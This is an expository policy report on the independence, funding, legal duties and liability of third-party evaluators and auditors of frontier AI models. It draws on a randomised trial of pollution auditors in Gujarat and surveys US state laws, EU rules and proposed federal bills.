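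Bak-Coleman judges independence by how it looks to a reasonable outsider, a standard he takes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR's staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them.

After that post, people involved in the Forum's work contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. That is the only response he reports. He then read the standard and published his objections on 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

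**Past employment.** On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month doesn't count. Scientific journals commonly set a look-back period for competing interests, which is 48 months at *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman names two people such a rule would have covered. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card before co-writing a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

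Bak-Coleman is clearly right about the wording. A 48-month rule also would not disqualify many experienced people, because the journal's rule determines what authors must disclose, not who may publish.

Evaluators can also keep financial and legal ties to a developer after leaving it, and a question about current employment would not reveal them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. She says more recent legal advice suggests the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable.

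One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate because job talks are not employment. METR listed the talks among its disclosures in the assessment, although this checklist question did not require it to, and that list is Bak-Coleman's source.

Disclosure warns readers but does not reduce the temptation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so a job there might have been worth a great deal. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone in job talks explain a dataset but bar that person from working on the conclusions.

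**Competitors' stakes.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention the developer's rivals. Under that clause alone, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Section 2.4 would still require the evaluator to disclose a rival's equity stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. The example therefore shows only an investment, which Goodfire would have to disclose if Anthropic still holds it.

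**Donors' holdings.** A donor to a nonprofit owns no part of it, so asking who holds equity in the evaluator will not reveal that its largest donor owns shares in the developer. The general duty in section 2.4 might cover those shares, but only if the evaluator considers them a relevant conflict. The direction of the bias is also less obvious than Bak-Coleman's comparisons with oil and tobacco suggest. By his own account, much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors worry about existential risk from AI. Donors with AI shares may prefer reassuring results, while donors who fear catastrophe may prefer to fund people who find danger. Readers who do not know who the donors are can only guess which way an evaluator might lean.

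**Future access.** Disclosure can't settle this objection, because every evaluator that hopes to be invited back has the same conflict. None of the AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes gives an evaluator a right to return. The September letter comes closer with its condition on retaliation, but the protections it specifies concern lawsuits and funding, so they don't cover a developer that declines to renew an invitation.

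Bak-Coleman illustrates several gaps with an invented evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, leaves her AI company to assess it, and accepts a job offer from her during the assessment. He writes that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. An honest evaluator would still have to report them under the general duty in section 2.4, but that duty lets evaluators decide what is relevant. If the checklist asked about these conflicts specifically, evaluators would have to give answers that someone could later prove false. The Forum could fix the employment question by adding a look-back period and the words "or is discussing a job with".

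Bak-Coleman goes too far when he describes the evaluations as "clearly captured". He documents ties, but he does not identify a finding that anyone softened because of them. He anticipates this objection and argues that legitimacy also depends on appearances. That is fair, but showing that such ties change results would require a different kind of evidence.

### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator.

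Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme the researchers studied, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories in the trial's control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping many of the measurements.

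The sample consisted of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
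- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Pollution from the factories under the new arrangement then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

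Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems and found that firms reported more truthfully when factories could no longer choose or pay them and someone might check their readings. The improvement therefore could not be explained just by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

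The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses had an effect of their own. They also argue that each change would be weak alone. With higher pay but no backchecks, auditors could take the extra money and still accept bribes. With backchecks but no random assignment, factories would still hire their own auditors, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

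Even occasional backchecks can be a serious threat to a careless or dishonest auditor. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being backchecked, an auditor who files five false reports has a 67% chance of having at least one of them backchecked. With ten false reports, the chance is 89%.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that hires a commercial evaluator chooses and pays its own checker, as the audited firms in Gujarat did. The trial there suggests that formal safeguards will do little while this arrangement remains, since Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of a ban for auditors. AEF-1 relies largely on disclosure, which is a weaker requirement than those rules.

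Backchecks would also work well for AI evaluations. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's runs on the same checkpoint, if the developer kept it available. The backcheckers in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited this class of factory, so they had the skills but did not compete for the same clients. University groups and government institutes could do the backchecks for AI.

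Other features of the trial have no counterpart in AI evaluation yet. Pollution has legal limits and a standard method of measurement, so two honest teams should get similar readings a few days apart. Honest evaluators testing an AI model may disagree because they used different scaffolds. A bonus for agreement could lead them to copy one another's method instead of improving it.

Random assignment also works better in a large market. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified evaluators. An evaluator that expects to work with every developer again soon still has a reason to please them all.

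A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator can often do without one. The factories presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. Without a similar threat of enforcement, better incentives for AI evaluators might produce more truthful reports but no safer models.

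The size of the effect is the result least likely to apply to AI. Auditors in Gujarat filed false numbers, perhaps without visiting the chimney. The documented problems in AI are subtler, such as favourable wording and missing context, and backchecks of the raw scores would miss most of them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

The clustering just below the legal limit suggests a simple test for AI. If developers' results bunched slightly under their danger thresholds, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious even without seeing the raw data. But the test needs many results and numerical thresholds, and AI has few of either. Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is a single case, which proves nothing by itself.

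### Ways to pay for independent checks

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The main options differ in who pays and who can influence the result.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who picks the evaluator | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated work | Foundations and individuals, plus free model use from developers | The developer | Access can end at any time |
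| Commercial assessor | The developer | The developer | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers jointly | Whoever runs the fund | Developers may run it |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Developers can stay out |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | Political pressure |

**Donated work** costs the developer least. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute support it, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it makes significant use of free *tokens*, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to find money to buy them, and no donor could replace access to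 an unreleased model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money too unpredictable and limited to support large-scale evaluation.

**Commercial assessors** can grow faster. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is far more than the few hundred thousand dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lightest audit, although much of it will go toward building capacity. Accenture will presumably want to earn its investment back, and its most likely customers are the companies it evaluates. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

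Professional accreditation might restrain a commercial assessor that became too friendly with its clients. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responds by asking who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would profit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The question is still a good one, because a developer free to choose any evaluator can choose a lenient one.

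**A pooled fund** would break the direct link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's report. The Tech Policy Press proposal would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum getting its founding members to provide the first money. The Forum already exists, so the fund would be quick to set up, but the Forum is also the developers' own association. An evaluator that upset one member might worry about how the others would react when the fund next awarded grants, so the fund would need a board that the companies did not control.

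**A clearinghouse** comes closest to the Gujarat model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (September 2026), proposes a new US federal body. The body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and, as a neutral intermediary, assign auditors to audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

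Good audits would probably cost more under this system than developers now pay. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the average price in the control group, because the old price had not covered the work. Accreditation would also require agreement on who counts as qualified. The European AI Office has held a workshop on this, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

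The weakest feature of the clearinghouse is that developers could choose whether to pay the fee, whereas factories in Gujarat could not opt out of random assignment. The companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or the government treated a refusal as a warning. The proposal's four main recommendations also leave out backchecks, although Duflo and colleagues thought that without them side payments could easily undermine a higher fee.

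Requiring audits would not be enough if lawmakers defined them badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which required audits that appear to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Such audits can protect companies more than the public, because a company can point to an audit it has passed.

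**Government evaluators** do not need a developer's fee or a donor's approval, and they can hold secrets that a nonprofit should not. But they have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies, usually on public salaries. Being independent of developers does not make them independent of politicians, who may want a domestic company to succeed or a foreign one to look dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US federal agencies more open to partisan influence, which would also be a problem for its own clearinghouse.

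Governments have so far spent some of their effort helping other evaluators. AISI, the UK institute, describes the international network's guidance as support for a growing group of third-party evaluators. Public institutes could also carry out the backchecks. They would need far fewer staff to repeat a random fifth of other teams' runs than to evaluate every model themselves, and the evaluators would not know in advance which runs would be repeated.

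## What the law requires each party to record, and who is liable for a false statement

Contracts still govern most of what passes between developers, evaluators and auditors, but laws in three American states and the European Union now cover parts of it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act applies, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. All of these laws place the penalties on developers, and none makes an evaluator accountable to the public for a wrong result.

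The California, New York and Illinois laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois generally follows the other two states but adds one requirement, an independent audit.

### Who must test, and who must be independent

None of the three states requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers, from January 2028, to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did.

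The European rules require more. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and developers that sign the Code also agree to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. The Code waives outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers could easily abuse the second exception if it were unclear who counted as qualified.

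The European Commission's AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it proposed to experts from 19 organisations that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant danger and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The requirement to be free from operational influence could be a problem for embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's computers and under its security rules. The AI Office reported some concerns from the participants and said its views might change.

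Under Illinois's independence rule for auditors, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. These rules prohibit the crudest forms of influence, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the following year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns money by installing a developer's models for customers could also audit that developer.

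The US federal government tests models under agreements with developers. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Executive Order 14409, also from 2026, added a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers that take part may have to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The public cannot check for mistakes either, because the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI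 model evaluation framework*).

The table shows how far each law reaches at the five handoffs.

| Handoff | California and New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and access, to the evaluator | Left to contract | Left to contract | The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time |
| Results, to the public | Developer publishes a summary | Developer publishes a summary | Developer reports to the AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
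| Evidence, to the auditor | No audit required | Auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary | No audit required, but the AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
| Opinion, to its readers | No audit required | Developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | No audit required |
| Findings, to whoever must act | Incident reports only | Incident reports, and the auditor's recommendations | Incident reports, and the AI Office can require changes |

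The first handoff is the least regulated in the United States, even though the evaluator's access to the model limits every later conclusion. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer complied with the Act even if the developer's outside evaluator had only two days with the model.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois law the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. The first audits will take place in 2028 at the earliest. Each year, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks and published reports. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit methods and the kinds of information examined. A lead auditor must sign the report.

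Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. But a process can run as intended and still produce a bad measurement. In the hypothetical audit of a hacking test, the auditor could confirm, without opening a run log, that the developer had set a threshold, commissioned the test and published a summary. The auditor would then miss the 20 crashed runs that the evaluator had counted as failures.

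The Act also supports a stricter reading, because the auditor must check compliance with the section that bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On that reading, the auditor has to check whether the developer's published claims are true. If a claim is based on a test score, the auditor has to trace the score back to the runs that produced it.

Even under the stricter reading, the auditor might not get the evidence. The Act entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes and to other materials the auditor reasonably needs. It does not mention logs that only the outside evaluator holds, and a developer cannot hand over files it never received. Developers could solve this by including a term in their contracts with evaluators that gives the auditor access to the evaluators' raw files.

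The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase refers to a detailed set of rules for financial accounts but has no settled meaning yet for frontier AI, so auditors will have to choose which standards to follow. ISAE 3000, from accounting, is an obvious candidate.

### What they must keep, and who may read it

An Illinois developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If it redacts a document it publishes under the Act, it must keep the redacted information for five years, as California also requires. The European Code asks developers to keep a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release. None of these rules clearly covers the transcripts and individual grades needed to recompute a score.

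Illinois does not require the auditor to keep any records. A developer may restrict the auditor's notes, forbid copying, and insist that the auditor read everything on site. These measures protect real secrets, but an auditor subject to all of them could leave with little more than the signed report. If the state later suspected a careless audit, it might have no file to examine. By contrast, accountants who audit companies listed in the United States must keep their working papers for seven years, and deliberately destroying them is a crime.

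Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer redacts the report itself, including the auditor's own words, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The Act does not entitle the auditor to tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the missing text, a right METR has had under its terms with Anthropic since October.

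State officials may not see much more than the public does, because the Act gives them access to the report on request "with redactions". But it also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some.

### When a developer's statement is false

California, New York and Illinois all penalise developers for false statements. The Illinois wording, which closely matches California's, forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

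In the invented example, the developer would struggle to defend its wording about "the model" as reasonable, because it knew the evaluator had tested an earlier checkpoint. It could more easily defend the 31% success rate, because the evaluator made the mistake with the crashed runs. The Act sets no penalty for the evaluator's mistake.

Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" would be a harder case under a law like this, because it matched the company's best guess but left out its doubts. An omission can make a statement misleading, but a state would have to show that this one was material to the risk. Anthropic could respond that METR agreed the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

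In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives only the attorney general a right to sue. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and a smaller share for the leading developers, which earn far more. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework.

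Fines under the EU's AI Act can be much larger. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. One ground for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The fine applies to the company that provides the model, so a European evaluator whose careless work led to a misleading answer would not face it.

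Illinois also protects a developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report dangers or violations to the authorities. Embedded evaluators do similar work but are employees of another organisation, so the protection probably doesn't cover them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its official name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the American approach as self-regulatory. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord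 to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December, as given in the White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

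The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the standards the auditors will apply are due. That could be useful if the auditors help to identify weak standards early, but helping to write the standards would make them less independent when they later judge compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing the report.

The accord's pledges are voluntary, and nothing in it enforces them, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that announced an audit it had not commissioned might break consumer protection or securities law, but a company could miss the deadline without breaking either.

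Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, on the basis of their public disclosures. On average, the companies earned about half of the available points. Outsiders cannot check whether some companies did more than they disclosed.

### The proposals before Congress

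In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. By early December, three substantial bills were under discussion, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

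Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. After similar criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrode some state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

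| Proposal | Who would do the checking | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could block it, and could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence, hired by the developer | An emergency order, after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
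| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | By convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, has the most detailed rules for private checkers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), large developers would need an annual audit of their compliance. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve an acceptable level of protection.

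That second judgment goes well beyond compliance. The summary defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely about whether protection meets that standard, and it would be hard to prove either wrong.

The July version is clearer about responsibility. A verifier could subcontract specialised work, such as a biology test, but would remain fully responsible for the assessment, so it could not blame an evaluator for a false conclusion. The bill also forbids material misrepresentations in any report or opinion. The summary describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for this part of the bill, but they apply to developers. The main penalty for a dishonest verifier would presumably be losing its licence.

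A licensing system could start with government examiners checking claims, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes in a separate framework from August. Accredited private firms would join them only once the market was robust enough to resist capture, and the government would always make the final decision. This avoids handing the work to a small group of firms that depend on the companies they check, but the government would have to recruit examiners quickly.

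The SAFE AI Act would also place government staff inside the companies, and they could not lose their posts for displeasing a developer. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November. The draft also goes furthest on liability, as it would make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

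Some lawmakers are also considering licensed verifiers. According to DLA Piper, a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire such verifiers, and a Virginia law orders officials to study the idea.

### How an accountant can be liable for a false opinion

An auditor is not automatically liable when accounts it approved turn out to be false, since a determined fraudster can deceive even a careful auditor. A person suing the auditor usually has to show that it was careless or dishonest, that they were entitled to rely on its opinion, and that they lost money as a result.

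The company that hired the auditor can sue for breach of contract or negligence, but other people have more difficulty. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet that accountants had certified without noticing that much of it was false. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim, reasoning that a single slip could otherwise expose accountants to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. It sent the lender's fraud claim to a new trial. Many American courts now also allow negligence claims from the limited group of people for whom the auditor knew its opinion was intended.

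Investors have a stronger right when a company sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue an accountant who certified a materially false statement in the company's registration documents. The accountant has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement; the buyers do not have to prove that it was careless. The accountant's best evidence is its own file, so auditors have a strong reason to keep full records.

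### Whether an AI evaluator could be

An AI evaluator could face the same kinds of claim, but most would be hard to win. A developer harmed by a careless test could sue for breach of contract, though it is unlikely to complain about an overly favourable result until something goes wrong. Members of the public would have to show that the evaluator meant people like them to rely on its report, and that it failed to meet a professional standard, of which the field has few. Even then, the evaluator could argue that the harm was caused by the developer's decision to release the model or by the criminal who misused it.

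American courts are more willing to hear such claims when a false assurance leads to injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes. An evaluator that declares a model "safe" gives a similar assurance. A report that a named checkpoint solved nine of forty exercises, with a two-hour limit, gives readers much less to rely on and is easier to defend.

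Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could also expose evaluators to liability. Besides accountants, Section 11 covers other experts whose profession gives authority to their statements, if they agree to be named as the source of a report used in the registration documents. If a developer cited an evaluator's report there with the evaluator's consent, and the report was materially false, investors might try to sue the evaluator as they would an accountant. An evaluator without good insurance would therefore have reason to refuse consent. Whether AI evaluation counts as a profession that gives authority to its members' statements is untested.

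Illinois leaves these questions to other law. The Act creates no private right to sue, but it preserves people's existing rights. Its instruction to follow generally accepted standards could also help future claimants, because a court could compare a careless audit with those standards.

### For and against liability

Liability would give evaluators a reason to resist the developer's influence, because an evaluator that described a borderline result too favorably might have to defend the description in court. An evaluator could also refuse a developer's request to soften a sentence by explaining that its insurer would object. People harmed by a careless assurance could claim compensation from the evaluator as well as the developer.

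The first argument against liability is the size of the possible losses. Under the Illinois Act, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or seriously harm more than 50 people. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost an estimated $600,000 at most, so a single claim for $1 billion would be more than 1,600 times the fee.

Suppose an audit firm does five such audits a year at $500,000 each, earning $2.5 million. If it faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion, its expected loss is $10 million a year, four times its income. An insurer would have to charge at least that much, and few would offer cover without decades of claims data to estimate the odds. The firm could limit its exposure by going bankrupt, but then most victims would receive nothing.

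Small nonprofits, including some of the most skilled evaluators, would probably leave the market first. Their work would pass to large consulting firms that can afford a lawsuit, and those firms are the most likely to have other business with developers. Such a market can support few competitors, as in accounting, where only four firms could audit the largest multinationals after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. A rule meant to make AI evaluators more independent could leave developers with two or three to choose from.

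Liability could also make reports less useful. METR published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A lawyer worried about lawsuits might have advised METR to publish nothing, or to add so many disclaimers that nobody could use the figures.

Brundage and colleagues want clear liability rules and rapid growth in the number of auditors. Lawmakers could reconcile these aims by making evaluators and auditors liable at first for what they can control, such as which checkpoint they tested, how many runs they discarded, whether they disclosed their conflicts of interest and whether they kept the files. A false statement about any of these is easy to prove, and an honest organisation can avoid making one. Evaluators would be liable for a prediction about catastrophe only if they knew it was false or were reckless. Lawmakers could also cap damages for ordinary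 carelessness, as Germany does for financial auditors.

The developer would then bear most of the liability for the harm itself, as the SAFE AI draft proposes. This could give developers a reason to want thorough evaluations, because they would have to pay for harm from dangers an evaluator missed. It might also make them reluctant to commission tests, because a claimant's lawyer could later quote the results against them. Lawmakers could keep developers from skipping the tests by making them compulsory, which no American state has yet done.

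## What happens after a finding: who must answer and who checks the repair

An evaluator can report a danger accurately, and the developer can describe that report accurately, without anyone having to remove the danger. Liability for false statements doesn't help, because nobody has made one. Whether the finding changes anything depends on the last handoff, from the people who found the problem to someone who can fix it.

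### Acknowledgement, decision, repair and retest

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 dangerous requests, each worded differently, and the safeguards let five through. The developer first has to confirm that it received the finding and name someone to deal with it. Managers then decide whether to fix the problem, restrict access to the model or accept the risk. Engineers make the repair, perhaps by retraining the classifier that screens requests. Finally, someone has to retest the system, because a repair that looks right may not work.

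| Step | Who controls it today | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The developer | A known address for uninvited findings, and a deadline for the reply |
| Decision | The developer's managers | A duty to give the evaluator reasons |
| Repair | The developer, or the owner of any outside system involved | An agreed completion date |
| Retest | The developer, unless it invites the evaluator back | A right for the evaluator to return |

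People who find a problem without being invited to look often don't know whom to tell, unlike evaluators working under a contract. According to a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, users, journalists and researchers tend to email a single company, post the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they are unsure where to report it. Software companies have dealt with this for longer, and Google paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for finding faults in its software. People who test AI models have mostly had neither such rewards nor legal protection, although OpenAI and Anthropic have started bounty programmes. The position paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes standardised flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers.

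Findings that a developer did not request are worth receiving. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, points out that policy debates tend to focus on tests by the developer or its contractors. Independent researchers far outnumber those testers and can react quickly when a new problem appears.

An evaluator who gets no answer has little leverage, because outside evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out.

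Developers also tend to judge their own repairs, and even an honest developer can be too generous, as OpenAI apparently was when it counted the gpt-oss recommendations it had followed. A retest can also be too small to reveal a failed repair. If the repair in the example did nothing and the safeguards still fail 5% of the time, a retest with 20 new requests has a 36% chance of finding no failures (0.95^20). As with an auditor's sample of records, it takes 59 to bring that chance below 5%. The requests have to be new because the developer may have trained the classifier on the five that got through.

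### How often developers respond in public

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides the most systematic evidence on what developers do with outside findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published it on 18 November 2026 through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

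Many findings call for no response, so the researchers kept only adverse results from empirical work that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard. They judged the hazard by the developers' own public safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to object that outsiders invented the standard. This left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

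They then looked for a public response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company had documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk.

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
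| Adverse findings that could be tracked | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 | 86% of significant-risk findings |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

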